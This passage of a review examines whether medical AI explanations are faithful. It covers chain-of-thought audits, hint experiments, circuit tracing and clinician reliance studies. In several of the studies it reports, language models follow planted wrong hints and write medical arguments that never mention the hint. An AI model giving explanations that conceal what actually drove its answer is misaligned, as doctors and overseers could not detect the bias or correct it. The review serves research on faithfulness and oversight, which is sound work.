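A low rate is not necessarily good either. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had the lowest rate at 25.6%, but its answer changed with no mention of the edit in its chain in 52.5% of cases. A distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 50.9%, and its answer changed with no mention of the edit in 35.8% of cases.

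The audit also included tests that do not depend on what a chain mentions. In one, the researchers cut a chain in half, deleted a step, replaced a key word, inserted a filler sentence or reordered the steps, and then let the model continue. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero. However, the model still had the original question and could work out the answer again. Average accuracy can also stay level when some answers become correct and others become incorrect.

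In another test, the nine standard open models answered without writing a chain. The median model was 0.4 percentage points less accurate with a chain than without one, and Llama-3.1-8B was 12.1 points less accurate with one. This is good evidence that these models did not need their chains to answer these questions. The result may not hold for cases that require long calculations or a patient's full history, because a model can answer many multiple-choice questions from recall.

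Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning they did not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, in which a chain misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative chain might still help a doctor check an answer against textbook knowledge, but it would not show how the model reached that answer.

The two clinicians judged whether 75 of the changed answers could have harmed patients. One considered 17.3% harmful and the other 33.3%. They agreed that ten were harmful, including one where the model changed its answer to "non-urgent" after a demographic edit, although the case looked like sepsis.

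### Removing the cited evidence

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, three closed models that the public uses widely. The 100 test questions came from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out one of these passages at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

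Removing steps lowered average accuracy by 2 points for ChatGPT, 1 for Claude and 5 for Gemini, yet the paper also reports that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. The discrepancy arises because the paper compares the share of incorrect answers that were corrected with the share of correct answers that were spoiled, and there were far fewer incorrect answers. ChatGPT, for example, answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. If a removal corrected 33% of the incorrect answers and spoiled 5% of the correct ones, which would fit the reported results, it would correct about 2.6 answers and spoil about 4.6. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

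Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed whole clinical concepts, such as a newborn's heart defects, from 150 MedQA questions. Across six models, removing a concept that the model had cited changed its answer in 23.3% of cases, with a rate of 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. They call this a correctness paradox and suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts.

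Redundant evidence could produce the same pattern, because a model that uses four clues to the same disease may still answer correctly when one is removed. A model with low confidence in its answer may change it after almost any edit, which would make the concepts it cites look important.

Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question without intending to change its clinical content. The table compares how often each kind of edit changed the answer.

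| Model | After harmless rewording | After removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposedly decisive concept. (GPT-4o-mini wrote the new versions and may have altered some clinical details.) Even the 23.3% therefore includes changes that probably had little to do with the concept. A better test would subtract the effect of harmless edits and remove several concepts together.

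Agreement between models does little to verify their reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. If two models give a hospital the same diagnosis, they may still have relied on different evidence.

### Wrong hints

The hint test gives a clearer result because the researchers know what they added. Afolabi and colleagues appended a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in its explanation in 51% of these cases, while the other two models almost never did.

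A doctor reading one of the silent explanations would see medical arguments for the wrong option but no sign of where it came from. However, the experiment used a blunt instruction, which models trained to follow instructions may treat as reliable information. A misleading remark in a referral letter would be a more realistic test.

A subtler cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then asked one whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. Other models may be more sensitive to position, since GPT-4o-mini lost 38.8 points of accuracy when Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options.

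These medical tests also use exam questions, whereas a patient's record may run to hundreds of documents, with later entries correcting earlier ones. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available instruments and found that faithfulness was the least developed part. They identified only one clinical study that removed stated reasons to test their effect, and it used multiple-choice questions.

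### Editing the model's own reasoning

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether rewriting a model's reasoning chain changes its answer to match. They asked two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, 1,000 questions each about radiology images. Their main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that had a fixed set of possible answers, mostly yes or no.

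A helper model changed one clinical detail in the original reasoning, for example from "enlarged heart" to "normal heart", and recorded which answer the edited text implied. The researchers then either added the edited text to the prompt as outside evidence, or used it in place of the tested model's own reasoning and let that model write only the answer. The table shows how often the answer matched the one implied by the edited text.

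| Edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own reasoning, edit to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own reasoning, edit to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without altering any clinical facts changed at most 3.3% of answers, so noise cannot explain these effects. LLaVA-Med's answers would appear mostly unaffected by its reasoning in the first test but mostly dependent on it in the second.

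Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that corrupted chains left accuracy unchanged. Xu and colleagues let the model continue reasoning after the damage, whereas Bhowal and colleagues required an immediate answer. Bhowal and colleagues also analysed only edits that implied a different answer. Replacing "enlarged" with "normal" reverses the conclusion, whereas deleting one of six steps may leave it intact.

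The chains were also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. A chain such as "the heart appears enlarged" already contains the answer to whether the heart is enlarged. A model that follows an edited version of that chain has used the text, but the experiment does not show why the model first wrote that the heart was enlarged. A shortcut in the image could have been the cause.

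The results for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they matter because confusing the two can lead to surgery on the wrong side. A radiologist who corrects "left" to "right" in the reasoning cannot assume that the model's answer will change to match.

The position of the text affected LLaVA-Med more than a statement about who wrote it. When the researchers labelled the edited text in the prompt "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med adopted its conclusion in only 16.0% of cases. MedGemma adopted it in 45.9%, about as often as when they labelled it as evidence. Software that summarises a model's earlier reasoning and passes the summary back to the model may therefore change how much that reasoning influences the model.

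### The dispute over what a chain leaves out

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not suffice as an explanation without further checks. They cite experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an answer inserted into the prompt only about 25% and 39% of the time. In other cases, a model makes an arithmetic error in its chain of thought and corrects it without saying so. For example, it gives the long side of a triangle as 16 but then uses the correct value of 13, so someone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

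They trace the problem partly to the architecture. A transformer processes many relations in parallel, while a text describes one step after another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, internal measurements indicated that it combined an approximate sum with memorised number patterns. But its written explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Researchers still often rely on a model's chain of thought as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. About 21.7% relied on the chain in this way, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

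Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. Any readable explanation omits something, and a chain that leaves out the hint may still describe other steps that mattered. They tested three small language models on general-knowledge questions, with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time in some.

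They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. Let x be the original question and c the chain the model wrote for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

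Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original question but using the new chain raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The new chain carries the hint's influence even if it never mentions a professor. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects of the professor hint for all three models on all three datasets, so the chains influenced the answers rather than only justifying them afterward.

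However, a hint can affect a model's answer through its written reasons without those reasons revealing the hint to a reader who needs to know about it. If a note in a patient's file leads a model to write one-sided arguments for pneumonia, those arguments may produce the diagnosis, but the doctor still cannot see that the note biased them.

The reply's evidence from repeated sampling is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16. They take the steady rise as a sign that the chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful, but the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as k grows. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would already give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A doctor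 normally sees only one response. For hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the examples, generating more responses hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the hint.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain need not describe every internal calculation, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Both papers recommend tests of causal effect. They disagree mainly about whether an omission should count as unfaithfulness. For a medical decision, an omitted factor matters if it was decisive and the doctor would have rejected it, whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful.

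Training and task also affect faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the experiment tested only hints that invite a model to agree with the user. Some researchers expect chains of thought to be most informative on hard problems, because a model that cannot solve a problem in one pass has to write down intermediate results. Bolla and colleagues saw a tendency in this direction, but had only 23 hard questions.

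This expectation may not hold for more capable models. If they can solve hard problems without visible reasoning, a task's difficulty is no longer good evidence that they needed the written steps.

### Features and activation patching

Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can examine the vectors inside it. Individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an internal vector x as a combination of a few "features" from a very large collection:

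$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a$$

Each number in the list a measures how active one feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ resemble x while penalising total activity, so most features are zero for any given input. Researchers then read texts that strongly activate a feature and label the feature accordingly, for example "preeclampsia", a dangerous disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

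A feature's label summarises a correlation. Texts about preeclampsia also tend to mention pregnancy and blood pressure, so a feature labelled "preeclampsia" may represent something broader. The feature may also be active during a decision without affecting it.

Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the vector from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. Suppose a model gives sepsis a probability of 0.8 when a note reports a fever and 0.2 when it does not. If copying one layer's vector from the first run into the second raises the probability to 0.65, it restores 0.45 of the 0.6 difference, or 75%. The copied vector therefore contains information that later layers can use to raise the probability.

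A correlation between the vector and the diagnosis could not establish that the vector affects the diagnosis, because both might follow from the fever. Patching avoids this problem by changing the vector while the text of the note stays the same. The percentage restored by patching cannot be read as the vector's share of the decision, because the same information can pass through another layer, which might restore 60% on its own. Even if patching changes nothing, the vector may still matter in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues describe a "Hydra effect", in which one internal route takes over when an experimenter blocks another.

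### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show how they combine. Their interactions are particularly hard to trace through the small networks that process each token, because a feature typically draws on very many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* trains a wider network with few active units, called a transcoder, to imitate the input-output behavior of one of these small networks. The transcoder then replaces that network in the analysis.

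Anthropic's researchers extended the idea in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. For a single prompt, the researchers draw a graph whose nodes include words, features and possible outputs. An edge's strength is the source feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming edges.

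The sums are exact only because the researchers keep the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed and add "error nodes" for everything the transcoder failed to reproduce. If a feature receives 4 units of input from one labelled feature, 3 from another and 1 from an error node, an eighth of its input comes from unexplained computation that cannot be traced further back.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

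The researchers then checked the graph against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model can use an internal representation of the state to find the capital, since an association between Texas features and the word "Austin" would not by itself predict that answer.

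In the paper's medical example, a model receives information about a patient and has to suggest a useful follow-up question. According to the central finding, quoted in a Korean blog post on medical uses of the model, the model's most likely suggestions were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, two important signs of preeclampsia. The model had activated features for preeclampsia, so it represented this possible diagnosis even though neither the prompt nor its output named it.

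For a doctor, this is closer to a reason than a highlighted blood pressure reading would be. But the features' activity is still only correlated with the suggested question. Showing that the possible diagnosis led to the question requires suppressing the preeclampsia features and finding that the suggestion changes, as the answer "Austin" did in the Dallas example.

These interventions have limits. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which may put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Covering parts of a breast scan with black patches causes a similar problem. The method also guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

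### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one internal explanation can pass the same test. Suppose a model suggests checking for protein in the urine if either of two internal routes is active, one starting from blood pressure and the other from liver results. In a patient with both abnormalities, both routes would be active, but a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would return only one route.

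Circuits can also differ in the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this in a small artificial model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct connections that gave the same outputs. The penalty for having many active features can encourage this. In the Dallas example, the equivalent mistake would be to replace Dallas → Texas → Austin with Dallas → Austin, which gives the same answer but omits the Texas feature.

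Swapping Texas for California can distinguish these two explanations, because the swap would have no effect if the model used only the direct connection. But a researcher has to suspect the intermediate step before testing for it. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. An investigator who used only one kind would miss this disagreement.

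Researchers have also begun to trace circuits in biological models. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* presents ProtoMech, which analyses ESM2, a transformer trained on protein sequences. ProtoMech's replacement model recovers 82–89% of ESM2's performance. This result is encouraging, but it measures performance rather than how much of each prediction a biologist can explain. Two models can perform equally well and compute their answers differently, and a feature that helps to reproduce a prediction may have no clear biological meaning.

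### How much of a decision remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a hospital could not assume that a graph would give such insight into its next difficult case. The examples they published were all successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

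Each graph also explains only part of the model's computation. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement without error corrections predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but the corrections have no interpretation. Because a complete graph can contain millions of edges, Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and a person has to group and label them.

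These percentages measure different things, so multiplying them would not give the share of a decision that the method explains. None of them covers how the model computes its attention weights, which the method treats as given. If a model uses the word "pregnant" in a clinical note, the graph can show what information moved from that word to a later one, but not why the model attended to "pregnant".

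A hospital can run the redaction and hint tests on a commercial product, but circuit tracing requires the model's internal vectors and an expensive second network trained on them. If the model is closed, the developer would have to do the tracing or give the hospital access to the vectors.

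## Experiments and surveys with clinicians

Researchers who study how clinicians use a prediction that comes with a heatmap or written rationale measure three outcomes: whether clinicians like the explanation because they find it clear or reassuring, whether their decisions become more accurate on average, and whether they get better at noticing when the model is wrong. Success on one outcome does not imply success on the others.

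Clinicians with the same average accuracy can differ in how well they catch a model's errors. Suppose a model gives correct yes-or-no advice on 80 of 100 scans. One radiologist follows 95% of the correct advice and overrides 20% of the wrong advice, which makes 76 + 4 = 80 correct answers. Another follows 85% of the correct advice and overrides 60% of the wrong advice, which makes 68 + 12 = 80. Both are 80% accurate, but the first accepts 16 of the model's 20 errors and the second accepts 8.

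*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which describes experiments with crowdworkers, defines overreliance as the percentage of incorrect AI predictions that a person accepts. The first radiologist's overreliance is 80% and the second's is 40%. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and its rate is 5% for the first radiologist and 15% for the second. Appropriate reliance requires both overreliance and under-reliance to be low.

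### A randomised experiment with biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large study in JAMA that tested whether clinicians catch a model's errors. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

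Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI, three with ratings from a standard model, and three with ratings from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

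| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model, heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model, heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 1.5 points more accurate, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence of an improvement.

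A heatmap that highlights the bones is arguably a good explanation of a model that responds to age, because it points to the shortcut. It helps only if the clinician notices that the highlighted area is irrelevant to pneumonia and concludes that the rating is unreliable. This may be hard on a chest X-ray, because the ribs lie over the lungs and a coarse heatmap of one can look like a heatmap of the other. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

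The cases were written descriptions. Biased models supplied half of the AI advice, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. Clinicians who work with one model for months might also learn its weaknesses, which they could not do in six cases.

The experiment tested heatmaps on X-rays and did not compare architectures, so it is not direct evidence about transformers. But the clinicians saw only a rating and a map, and an image transformer can produce both. It can also learn to use bone density as a sign of age. Clinicians would probably find a highlighted rib just as hard to interpret if the rating came from a transformer. The size of the effect could differ, because the same heatmap method can produce much better or worse maps on a transformer than on a convolutional network.

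### What the explanation adds to the prediction

To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, an experiment needs to test the prediction both with and without the explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe one that did this with 35 neurosurgeons. They graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both.

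The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant. When neurosurgeons changed a decision after seeing the heatmap, they were wrong 31% of the time. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, there were 875 readings, and 0.8 points is a net gain of 7 correct answers. About 13 changes from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong would fit both figures. The neurosurgeons saw the heatmap last, so some of the changes may have come from looking at the scan again.

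Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues also used three stages in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, with a model that explains its estimates by comparison with learned examples. The model's predictions reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Without the prediction-only stage, the experiment would have measured only the combined effect of predictions and explanations, and readers might easily have mistaken the 7.8-day improvement for a benefit of the explanations.

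*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence as well as accuracy. The researchers asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes, or their absence, in 18 photographs of children's faces. Each geneticist gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a convolutional network and then diagnosed the photograph again. The researchers chose photographs so that the network was right on 12 and wrong on 6. Eighteen geneticists saw only the network's predictions, and 13 also saw saliency maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth.

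| Average change after seeing the AI output | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right (scale from −2 to 2) | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The maps made no detectable difference to accuracy. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by about 21 points in both groups. The geneticists who saw maps lost slightly more confidence in those cases, which suggests that the maps raised doubts without leading them to the right diagnosis. Such doubts could be useful in a clinic that sends uncertain cases to a second specialist. But the groups were small, and the difference in confidence is less than a tenth of a point on a scale that spans four points.

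Explanations can also have little effect in routine work. Ud Din and colleagues describe a deployment in an emergency department, where 45 physicians saw a model's output with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A significant improvement was reported for another deployment, in which clinicians at three centres graded narrowing of the carotid artery.

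### Beginners and experts

Less experienced users often gain more from AI advice. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which 223 physicians read eight chest X-rays, and AI advice improved the non-specialists' interpretation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that recommends insulin doses to hospital doctors and lists the ten most important reasons for each dose. With its help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, although they too reported more confidence.

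The insulin system also shows how an explanation can become more plausible but less faithful to the model. He and colleagues started with a relative of Shapley values that scores both single features and pairs of features, such as a blood glucose reading together with an insulin dose. Three specialists reviewed the explanations and identified those that conflicted with medical knowledge. The engineers turned these objections into penalties in the formula that calculates the scores, and repeated the process until the specialists agreed with the results. The dosing model stayed the same, so if it relied on a medically unreasonable factor, the penalties could remove that factor from the explanation while it continued to affect the dose.

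HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which lay people judged whether moles were cancerous and clinicians listed possible diagnoses. Every type of explanation made the lay participants more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. Users relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion.

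Given that last result, a simple precaution would be to ask doctors for their own diagnosis before the software shows its advice. This would take extra time, however, and would not prevent a doctor from abandoning a correct first diagnosis, as the geneticists sometimes did.

### The wider evidence on medical images

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. In 37 of them, the explanations were attribution maps or similar feature scores. The table shows how the results differed by outcome and includes only studies that measured the outcome directly.

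| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians mostly liked the explanations, but only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected them from the model's errors. Two of those found a benefit. In one of the studies that found no benefit, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using progressively more detailed explanations. Compared with the simplest version, the added detail made the output harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered accuracy.

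The other negative result is less clear because Ud Din and colleagues describe it in two ways. Ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, but the paper says once that this was on deliberately misclassified cases and once that it was for AI predictions in general. Complying that often with wrong predictions would be alarming, but complying that often overall could be reasonable if the model was usually right.

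Even the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions overstate what explanations contribute. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as one of them, although nearly all of that rise came from the prediction, not the explanation. They also describe the geneticists as highly satisfied with the saliency maps, but Sümer and colleagues report that their participants were sceptical of the explanations.

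The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 evaluators, and only eight had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' adjusted standard. A count of positive results gives a study with six clinicians the same weight as one with 97. Ud Din and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the tasks and measures differed too much. None of the studies examined whether clinicians learned over time when to rely on a model.

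Evidence about transformers is especially scarce. Grad-CAM, originally a method for convolutional networks, appeared in 20 of the 51 studies, while maps of attention weights appeared in only two.

### Examples, concepts and opposing arguments

The review is more favourable to two other types of explanation. Example-based explanations show similar cases, or an altered image that would have received a different label. Concept-based explanations use clinical terms, such as the presence of an anatomical landmark. Both could help a doctor more than a heatmap because the doctor can compare them with the patient or with medical knowledge.

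In one of the experiments behind this view, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of an image with the parts that mattered to the model marked. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with the clearest benefit for specialists. In another, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust matched the model's reliability more closely. These two positive results on resistance to wrong predictions are encouraging, but they come from a total of 26 participants.

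The largest experiment in favour of examples randomly assigned 118 people to see altered images, LIME maps or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The altered images scored clearly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, although the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians. Those outcomes also measure how much people liked the explanations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the explanations improve diagnosis.

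The best evidence for concept-based explanations comes from fetal ultrasound. At six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality to be useful in roughly three quarters of cases. In studies of prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly because the maps often marked the wrong place, while seven others did better with interactive explanations based on concepts. This comparison is rough because the studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

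In an experiment with six clinicians, scores for visual attributes and comparisons with typical examples increased confidence in the model's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong. An explanation that uses a familiar clinical term can thus make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under attribution maps, but the explanations were concept-based and example-based.

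### Rejecting correct advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to check 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The participants read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the image. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved performance, particularly for patients whose bleeding was hard to detect.

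*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from the version of the study published in The Lancet Digital Health in October 2026. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers took part, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading alone (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. Reading time did not fall significantly.

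That comparison includes the benefit of receiving correct advice at all, so the odds ratio of 1.84 does not measure the effect of the annotations alone. The comparison also leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. The reduction in rejected advice is more relevant to explanations. A reader can look at the marked spot and check for blood, which may be why these annotations helped while heatmaps of biased models did not.

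How much harm under-reliance and overreliance each do depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of correct advice and accepts 40% of wrong advice. If the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, the reader makes six errors from under-reliance and four from overreliance. If it is right on only 25, the reader makes about four errors from under-reliance and ten from overreliance. The balance may also differ between groups in the same hospital, because a model can be right for 80% of all patients but for a much smaller share of those over age 80.

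*Calibrating Reliance* reports the same pattern in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals across six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and heart tracings. Participants first decided alone and then saw the AI's advice. The advice raised average accuracy by two percentage points, but appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Ignoring useful advice was the more common and more damaging mistake.

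*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an economic experiment with professional radiologists, identifies two reasoning errors behind such results. The radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although both can depend on the same image. For example, suppose disease and no disease are equally likely before anyone sees the scan, and a radiologist and a model each estimate an 80% probability of disease. If their opinions are independent, the combined probability should be 94%, but if both rely on the same shadow in the image, it should stay near 80%. A heatmap could help with the second error if it showed that the model had used different evidence from the radiologist, but only if the heatmap was faithful.

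### Written explanations from language models

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence about transformers, although they test written explanations rather than heatmaps. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists performed best when a model set out its reasoning step by step, and this format also helped them rely on the model more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

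The written steps can help in this way even if they are not faithful, because a radiologist can check on the scan whether a lesion has the smooth edge the model describes.

Persuasive text can also do harm. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment with ten readers. Good rationales led them to adopt correct advice but might have made them too willing to accept wrong advice. The researchers suggest that expertise offers some protection. In the skin disease experiments, written explanations raised lay people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and users often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

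*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on reasoning puzzles instead of medical cases. People who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the model's correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of the incorrect ones. For people who saw the model's probability instead, the rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant, so they can only illustrate the trade-off. If the rates were accurate, written explanations would lead to more correct answers overall when the model was right more than about 72% of the time, and probabilities would be better below that. People who saw written explanations would recover from fewer of the model's errors at any level of model accuracy.

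The format of an explanation may affect clinicians' trust and mental effort more than their accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each, with advice from a conversational AI that was explained with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy, but it changed completion time, mental effort and trust. Highlighted text received the highest trust ratings, and flowcharts took the longest. However, accuracy was above 95% even when the AI was less reliable, so no format could have improved it much.

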